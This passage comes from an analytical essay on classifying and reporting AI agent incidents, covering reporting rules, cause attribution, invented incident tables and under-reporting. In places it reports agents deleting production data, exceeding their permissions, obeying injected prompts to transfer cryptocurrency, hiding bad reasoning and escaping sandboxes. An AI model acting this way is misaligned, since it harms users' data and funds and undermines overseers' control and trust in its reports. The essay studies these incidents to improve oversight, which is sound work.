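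Separate rules apply to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses a but-for test, under which a system is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. This includes indirect causes, as when a doctor relies on a system's wrong analysis of a scan. The draft would exclude incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users", but it doesn't explain how to treat incidents to which both a user's error and the system's behaviour contributed. A provider could read the exclusion as permission not to report these incidents, and the reports regulators receive would then understate user error.

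The accompanying form, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has a text box for the "likely causality" and, in the final report, another for possible root causes and "causative factors". The plural wording allows for joint causes, but the answers are free text, so someone would have to code them before counting them.

The draft guidance is stronger on evidence. A provider must not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before informing the authorities. The Commission's examples include software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files. This duty applies to the AI system's provider, so a cloud host in Railway's position could still change its delete command within days, as Railway did. The change was good for Railway's customers, but an investigator trying to reproduce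 the event would need a record of how the old command worked.

The American laws require much less. California's SB 53 requires the date of a critical safety incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether it involved a company's internal use of a model. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, had a similar list without the item on internal use, and lawmakers later amended it to bring it closer to California's law. A company could explain the causes in its description, but neither text requires it to. Matias and Zhang say that no standards exist for analysing AI incidents afterwards, so a company that wanted to explain the causes would have to invent its own method.

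| Scheme | Chain of events | Root cause | Where reports go |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | AI Office and national authorities; no duty to publish |
| EU draft guidance and form for high-risk systems | Only as a description with likely causality | Yes, in the final report | National authorities; no duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 | No | No | State emergency office; exempt from public records requests, with anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
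| New York, RAISE bill of June 2025 | No | No | State officials |

So even a thorough official report may never reach the AI Incident Database, and many agent incidents will not lead to an official report. SB 53 mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and California officials considered even the break-in at Hugging Face to be below its threshold. Under the EU Code, whether the PocketOS deletion required a report would depend on whether a temporary loss of data counts as serious harm to property.

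These duties also fall mostly on the companies that develop AI, while the evidence for a chain is spread among several parties. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, show what that can add with an example from aviation. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports in a US database of aircraft collisions with wildlife, and added information to another 7 per cent that others had already filed. A full account of the PocketOS incident would need reports from at least four companies: PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway.

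### Privacy, cost, hindsight and unreliable reasoning

An agent's log may contain its user's emails, customer records and passwords, as well as the developer's trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies remove sensitive details from routine reports and show full logs only to investigators. Aviation went further by using a neutral intermediary. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that the US aviation regulator asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to receive the reports and remove identifying details. This would be harder to copy for AI. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but readers can identify the companies in a report about a coding agent that wiped a car rental platform, even if the report doesn't name them.

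Companies may also fear that a frank account will be used against them. The Commission states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because fear of fines discourages voluntary reports. They suggest a separate system for each. A confidential system could collect full chains of causes, and regulators could use the other to decide who should pay.

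The objection about time and storage is partly right. A coder working from a press article can't fill in 12 rows in the few minutes that the GMF taxonomy takes, and companies would have to store far more data. Ezell and colleagues propose keeping logs longer where agents handle money or other sensitive tasks, and the EU Code lets the detail of a report vary with the severity of the incident. Public databases could do something similar by building full chains for a few dozen well-documented cases a year and marking the rest as unknown. Engineers would learn more from those chains than from guesses at the main cause of another thousand incidents.

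Hindsight is a harder problem, because once a database is gone, every earlier shortcut looks like a cause, including many that other companies take daily without harm. The but-for test doesn't help much, since a shortcut can pass it and still have looked reasonable at the time. A better safeguard is to record what each party knew beforehand. Crane writes that he would never have stored the token if he had known it could delete volumes, so PocketOS's mistake looks worse now than it would have in March. Railway's position is different because another customer had reported the same kind of loss 11 days earlier. HFACS has a category for known problems that supervisors fail to correct, and it should be applied using evidence dated before the accident.

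The most serious objection is that much of the cognitive part of a chain depends on the agent's written reasoning, which may be unreliable. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that this text doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision. They also cite research showing that models can learn to hide bad behaviour when developers penalise them for reasoning about it. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning (training by reward) gives models an incentive to mislead incident investigators, and that there is no reliable way to minimise the problem.

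For these reasons, a coder should treat a reasoning log as proof of what the model wrote but only as a clue to why it acted. The log is still better evidence than a confession the user requests after the damage, because the model wrote it before anyone had accused it. Investigators can also test the log by experiment, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5. Suppose Cursor's log showed that the agent wrote, just before deleting the volume, that the volume belonged to staging. An investigator could restart the run from that point in a copy of the system and tell the agent that the volume held production data. If the agent stopped, the mistaken assumption probably mattered. If it deleted the volume anyway, the coder should move the error from understanding to decision-making.

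## Do single-cause fields distort the picture of agent risk?

Investigators will rarely establish an incident's full chain of causes, because companies hold the logs and the work is slow. Most records will name one main cause at best, and readers will use the totals for each cause to decide what to fix. Those totals can mislead even when every label is defensible. As epidemiologists worked out decades ago, when a harm needs several causes to occur, removing any one of them would prevent it, so counting the harm under only one cause understates how much fixing the others would help.

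### Why shares of blame can exceed 100 per cent

In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed a model of disease in which causes act in combination. According to *Educational note*, he defined a cause as something that "initiates or permits, alone or in conjunction with other causes" a sequence of events that leads to an effect. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, call a complete set of conditions that makes a disease inevitable a sufficient cause, and each condition in the set a component cause. Every component is needed, so removing any one prevents that case of the disease, or at least delays it. Doctors can therefore prevent a case without knowing all its causes.

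Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with invented rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people per year. The rate is 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink alcohol, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke, and 12 for those who do both. If the differences are entirely causal, people who do both would have had a rate of 3 without smoking, so smoking accounts for (12 − 3) / 12, or 75 per cent, of their cases. Without alcohol, their rate would have been 4, so drinking accounts for (12 − 4) / 12, or 67 per cent. The two shares add up to 142 per cent because some cases needed both causes and are counted under each. With more causes, the sum can grow without limit.

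People who expect such shares to add up to 100 per cent can draw false conclusions. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40 per cent of cancer was attributable to workplace exposures. Some critics added up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and other factors, and argued that much less than 40 per cent was left. Rothman and Greenland call this rebuttal fallacious, whatever the true figure, because it assumes that each cancer has only one cause. A reader of the AIID could make the same mistake by seeing AI as the main cause of 71 per cent of incidents and concluding that better human decisions could have prevented at most the other 29 per cent.

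### Ten invented incidents

The ten incidents in this table are made up. "Yes" means the factor passes the but-for test. "Broad permissions" here means access the agent did not need for its task, which is a kind of user configuration. The last column shows one reasonable coder's choice of main cause.

| Invented incident | Broad permissions | Agent decision | Plain error | Main cause chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
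| 1. Asked to tidy test files, an agent deletes live data | Yes | Yes | No | Agent decision |
| 2. An agent cancels the wrong hotel booking because the hotel's software shows the wrong guest | No | No | Yes | Plain error |
| 3. Asked to draft a newsletter, an agent also sends it | Yes | Yes | No | Agent decision |
| 4. An agent with no refund limit repays €900 instead of €9 because of a pricing bug | Yes | No | Yes | Plain error |
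| 5. An agent that only needs to read a folder publishes it, because a faulty command shares files instead of opening them | Yes | No | Yes | Broad permissions |
| 6. An agent whose job is to answer customers insults one | No | Yes | No | Agent decision |
| 7. A bug blocks the payroll, so an agent uses an administrator's login and pays everyone twice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agent decision |
| 8. After a false alarm, an agent shuts down a website it was only meant to monitor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Plain error |
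| 9. Asked to correct a spelling mistake on a website, an agent rewrites the prices | Yes | Yes | No | Broad permissions |
| 10. A calendar bug shows a client as absent, and the agent that manages bookings gives away the appointment | No | Yes | Yes | Agent decision |

Based on the permissions column, narrower permissions would have prevented seven of these incidents, but a reader who has only the last column would count two. The next table compares the totals, and its last column shows the fewest and the most incidents that a coder could reasonably assign to each factor as the main cause.

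| Factor | As main cause | As contributing factor | Possible range as main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad permissions | 2 | 7 | 0 to 7 |
| Agent decision | 5 | 7 | 1 to 7 |
| Plain error | 3 | 6 | 1 to 6 |
| Total | 10 | 20 | |

A manager who saw only the main causes would deal with permissions last, although they contributed to as many incidents as the agents' decisions did. Counts of contributing factors can also mislead, because adding them doesn't predict the combined effect of two remedies. Narrower permissions would have prevented seven incidents and removing all errors would have prevented six, but doing both would have prevented only nine, because four incidents needed both factors and so appear in both counts.

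Seven is also an upper limit, and the real number is probably lower. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, argues that the "preventable" share of a disease means little unless somebody can name an intervention that removes the cause and changes nothing else. Persuading people to eat differently and offering them liposuction would both reduce obesity, but with different effects on deaths. Restricting an agent's permissions may also change other behavior. An agent with a narrower token may look for another one, much as the PocketOS agent did when its credentials failed, and staff who tire of restrictions may share an administrator's password. This still doesn't support the answer of two, which depends on how the coder ranked the causes and not on how well restrictions work.

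### Losing the user's part

In the ten invented cases, the main-cause field hides most of the user's contribution. The AIID's codes for PocketOS similarly hide the role of the company's exposed token.

The AI Incident Database seems to record shared causes rarely, since only 8 of 988 incidents have the Entity value for ambiguous cases. It also lists the five largest of the MIT taxonomy's seven domains, which together hold 948 incidents. If the total is again 988, the other two domains hold only about 40 incidents, and one of those domains covers overreliance and unsafe use.

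These figures don't show how many agent incidents had a human cause that the codes omit. Telukunta and colleagues came closest to measuring this, but they relied on secondary codes that different models seldom agreed on. For now, the claim that single-cause fields often leave out human causes rests on a few well-documented cases and on the fact that such a field can record only one cause.

Road safety offers a fuller example of how readers misuse a single label. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigated a sample of 5,470 crashes from 2005 to 2007 and normally gave each crash one "critical reason", often the last failure before the crash. *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2018) reports that the agency assigned that reason to drivers in 94 per cent of crashes, and to vehicles and the environment in about 2 per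 cent each.

In one crash that NHTSA described to Congress, a pickup truck lost control in the rain while overtaking a minivan. Its rear tyres had 1/32 of an inch of tread left, less than a millimetre, and the driver had felt the back of the truck slip. The researchers listed the tyres and the wet road as associated factors, but recorded driving too fast for heavy rain as the critical reason. A table that lists only critical reasons would therefore leave out the worn tyres.

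NHTSA warns several times that a critical reason is not the cause of a crash and doesn't assign fault. A Maine resident still attached the statistics to testimony on a state bill, arguing that vehicle inspections were worthless because vehicle condition accounted for only 2 per cent of accidents. The figure doesn't support that conclusion, because better tyres might have prevented some crashes that the researchers assigned to drivers. The researchers also identified vehicle problems mainly by looking at the outside of the vehicle, so they could have missed many internal faults.

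Rothman and Greenland note that people think of a light switch as the cause of the light because it acts last, although the light also needs wiring, power and a working bulb. The last to act is usually the driver in a car crash and the agent in an agent incident, so treating the last act as the cause overstates the agent's share and understates what users and suppliers contributed.

A multi-label field would correct this only if coders had evidence to put in it, and the registry's tool-access field is still empty.

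### Losing the agent's part

Coders make the opposite error when they file a case as human misuse and leave out what the AI system did. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that people who divide risks into misuse and accidents tend to look only at the last step in a causal chain. If they see misuse, they focus on the motives of the person responsible and their access to the technology.

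An attack on a trading agent shows what a single-cause field can leave out. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who reached the agent's dashboard and used deceptive prompts to make the agent transfer money. Nobody saw the queued instructions until 55.5 ether (about $106,200 in cryptocurrency) had left the wallet. A coder using the MIT taxonomy would probably choose the fraud subdomain and name a human as the main cause. That describes the attacker fairly, but it omits the agent's compliance and the lack of any warning to the owner about pending transfers, both of which the owner could do something about.

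A company's statement can have the same effect without any attacker. A coder who accepted Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage would enter a human cause, and the record would omit the agent's reported decision to delete the environment.

There is little evidence on how often single-cause fields distort the picture of agent risk. "Malicious actors and misuse" is the largest domain in the AIID, with 283 incidents against 261 for AI system failures, but no published count shows how many of the 283 also involved a faulty or overly compliant system. Hoffmann suspects that the press covers human misuse more than less spectacular harms, which would make the misuse category look larger than it is.

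This error understates the agent's part. In the Entity field, it is probably less common than the opposite error, which leaves out the user's part, because the classifier often seems to name the AI system even when somebody meant to do harm. Some of these errors may cancel out in the totals, but an engineer searching the database for agents that obeyed an attacker would still miss the misclassified cases.

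### Choosing between equally good labels

Levine points out that when two factors produce an outcome together, attributing it to one of them is often arbitrary. In the invented example, coders who agreed on every fact could report anything from zero to seven incidents caused mainly by broad permissions. The registry's range of 27 to 42 per cent for realised harm is a real but narrower measure of such doubt. Nobody has published a similar range for the Entity field.

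Coders' errors in doubtful cases tend to lean in one direction because coders have habits, such as choosing whichever party acted last, and notice differences more readily than conditions that never change. Rothman and Greenland give the example of chickens that develop yellow legs only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds sees the trait in only one and thinks it is genetic. Another farmer keeps only that breed, feeds some birds white corn, and concludes that the trait comes from diet. Both causes are necessary, and there is no sensible way to divide the credit between them.

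The same disagreement arises over agent incidents. A cloud host that sees one coding agent at a hundred companies will notice that the companies with broad access tokens lose data. A company that gives all its agents the same broad token will notice that only one of them deletes things. The host can reasonably name the tokens as the main cause, and the company can reasonably name the agent. A database that gets most of its reports from one side will reflect that side's view.

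A language model that chooses the label and always resolves ties the same way makes the records easier to compare, but it also turns an arbitrary choice into a consistent bias. The identical codes for Replit and PocketOS would fit a bias towards the AI label, though two incidents are far too few to establish one.

### Trends that follow the labels

A chart of causes over time can shift because coders changed their rules or received different kinds of reports. The MIT tracker and the AIID's taxonomy page give different shares of intentional incidents under the same taxonomy. In the registry, Kumar and colleagues found that the share of records with realised harm varies from year to year with the mix of attacks, safety failures, vulnerability reports and demonstrations. They warn against treating these changes as a trend in risk.

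The effect of press framing is harder to measure, but a 2018 crash shows how it could work. After an Uber self-driving car killed somebody, commentators first blamed the "incredibly brittle" vision systems of such vehicles. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that investigations later showed the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cuts to the self-driving unit.

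A coder working from the first commentary would have blamed the AI system, while one who waited for the investigations would have blamed people. If a database began to code incidents sooner after the event, its share of AI-caused harm could rise even if the systems had not changed. No study in the agent literature has measured this effect. It could raise or lower the share, because headlines about rogue agents encourage coders to choose AI, while companies' statements about user error encourage them to choose a human cause.

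Changes in the rules are easier to control for. Whenever a database adopts a new model or new instructions, its staff could code a few hundred old incidents under both versions and publish how the results differ. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's planned reclassification would be a good time to start.

### The case for one label

Single labels have two advantages. An editor with one news article can usually work out who acted last, whereas listing every contributing factor takes more time and better evidence. Readers can also compare totals from year to year if the rule stays the same, even when the label is crude.

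A single label can also be easier to agree on. The models that Telukunta and colleagues compared agreed far better on the main layer than on the secondary codes, which is a strong argument for single labels in automated coding. The argument is weaker for trained people, since Wang and colleagues' coders reached high agreement even though they could assign several failure modes to an incident.

Misuse and malfunction also call for different remedies, which is why Hoffmann defends separate categories. If a fraudster orders an agent to empty other people's accounts, restricting the fraudster's access may do far more good than fixing the agent's bugs. A single label works well for cases like this, where one factor clearly matters most. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that the distinction has been useful but want analysts to also consider the incentives and competitive pressures that shape what people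 do.

The best argument against multi-label fields is that coders might tick everything. Rothman and Greenland point out that every disease is 100 per cent environmental and 100 per cent genetic if the categories are broad enough. Even a death by lightning has a genetic component, because genes influence who is likely to be outdoors in a storm. Levine adds that analysts can raise a factor's share by defining it more broadly. If the factor is being over 15, for example, it accounts for all breast cancer. A "human decision" box would be just as uninformative, because somebody decided to deploy the agent in every incident.

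So the labels have to be narrow. "The agent had access its task did not require" is a useful label because it doesn't apply to every incident. Coders seem able to be selective with existing schemes, since the registry's OWASP codes and Wang and colleagues' failure modes both average about two per incident.

### A primary cause plus contributing factors

A database could keep one primary cause and list the contributing factors next to it, as NASA's aviation reporting system does. Kumar and colleagues do something similar with the OWASP codes in their registry, putting the dominant code first and adding any others the evidence supports.

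American death certificates have a similar design, and they show that extra fields can't correct the picture if the published totals ignore them. A doctor can record diabetes as the underlying cause of death, as an intermediate cause, or as another contributing condition, but the usual national estimates count only the underlying cause. By that count, diabetes causes 3.3 to 3.7 per cent of deaths. In Boston University's *US Deaths from Diabetes Significantly Underestimated*, the researchers Andrew Stokes and Samuel Preston say that the true proportion is significantly higher, and that diabetes was the third leading cause of death in the United States in 2010.

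An incident database that adopts the compromise should therefore publish both sets of counts together. It would also help to define the primary field by a fact, such as who took the last consequential step, and to leave the word "cause" out of its name. The Maine testimony suggests that careful naming won't stop every misreading, but "last actor: AI agent" makes it less tempting to conclude that permissions didn't matter.

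Databases could also count combinations. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes a statistical method that assigns weights to whole combinations of causes, so that the total is exactly 100 per cent. For incidents, a simple count would do much the same job:

| Factors that were necessary | Invented incidents |
|---|---|
| Broad permissions and agent decision | 3 |
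| Broad permissions and plain error | 2 |
| All three | 2 |
| Agent decision and plain error | 1 |
| Agent decision only | 1 |
| Plain error only | 1 |

This table adds up to ten, as a table of main causes would, but nobody had to rank the causes. Adding the first three rows gives the correct total of seven for permissions. The method suits short lists of factors because three factors have only seven possible combinations, while Wang and colleagues' 12 failure modes would have 4,095.

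### What never reaches a database

Even perfect coding would describe only reported incidents. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which AI models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. According to unnamed sources, models had bypassed guardrails, hijacked websites and escaped from sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test them. The episodes occurred in recent months, both in internal tests and in the real world, and many were not yet public.

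The figure is larger than any of the databases' totals, but it counts different things. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused real harm, and some were failed attempts, so many would be hazards at most under the OECD's definitions. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Mills also notes that developers conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many episodes.

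Anthropic's July review covered more than 141,000 test runs but led to only three records in the AIID. Public records therefore contain very little information about the far more common cases in which a model tried something it shouldn't have and failed, or succeeded without hurting anyone.

The databases also miss incidents outside the laboratories. Wang and colleagues found six incidents in both AIAAIC's 20 "agent" titles and the AIID's 16. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate animal populations, and here it gives a rough idea of how many incidents are missing. The AIID has six of AIAAIC's 20, or 30 per cent. If the two repositories collected incidents independently, the AIID's 16 would also be about 30 per cent of all such incidents, for a total of about 53. Together the repositories hold 30, so about 23 would be in neither.

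That estimate is very rough. Both repositories depend heavily on the press, so incidents that never made the news are likely to be missing from both, and the true gap may be larger. But some incidents may be in both repositories under titles that don't mention agents. Kumar and colleagues caution that duplicates among overlapping sources can't reveal how many events nobody disclosed.

A survey would be a better way to estimate how many harmful agent incidents the public databases miss. NHTSA asked people by telephone about 2,299 crashes and estimated that about 30 per cent of crashes are not reported to the police. Most of the unreported crashes damaged only property. Researchers could ask a random sample of companies that use agents whether the agents have deleted data, made unwanted purchases or leaked files. Until somebody does, nobody can say whether the databases contain half of the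 harmful incidents or one in a thousand.

Selection also limits what the databases can show about permissions. To calculate how much risk broad permissions add, a researcher would need the rate of harm among agents with narrow permissions, including those that worked for months without trouble. Incident databases don't record uneventful deployments, and Kumar and colleagues note that people seldom report controls that worked. A well-coded database could show that broad permissions were necessary for, say, 70 per cent of recorded harms, but not how much more dangerous they make an agent.

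Selection is a bigger problem than coding for estimating how often agents cause harm, because recoding the existing records can't recover the missing ones. Coding matters more for preventing another incident like PocketOS, since a single record that includes the token and the immediate deletion is enough to identify two possible fixes.

In August 2026 a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed a reporting framework for cyber incidents involving AI that could help with both problems. Participating companies would have to disclose certain agent mishaps and preserve detailed records of what went wrong, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

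The design of the cause field would matter more if there were more reports. Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model sought to escape a sandbox in 1.5 per cent of certain test runs, and Mills adds that the task in those runs was impossible to solve without escaping. The tester's choice of task and the model's decision both contributed to each attempt. If companies released thousands of such episodes to a database with a single-choice cause field, coders would probably enter AI for nearly all of them. A chart of the data would then show a surge in harm and near-harm caused by AI, even though the surge partly reflected how the testers had designed their tests.
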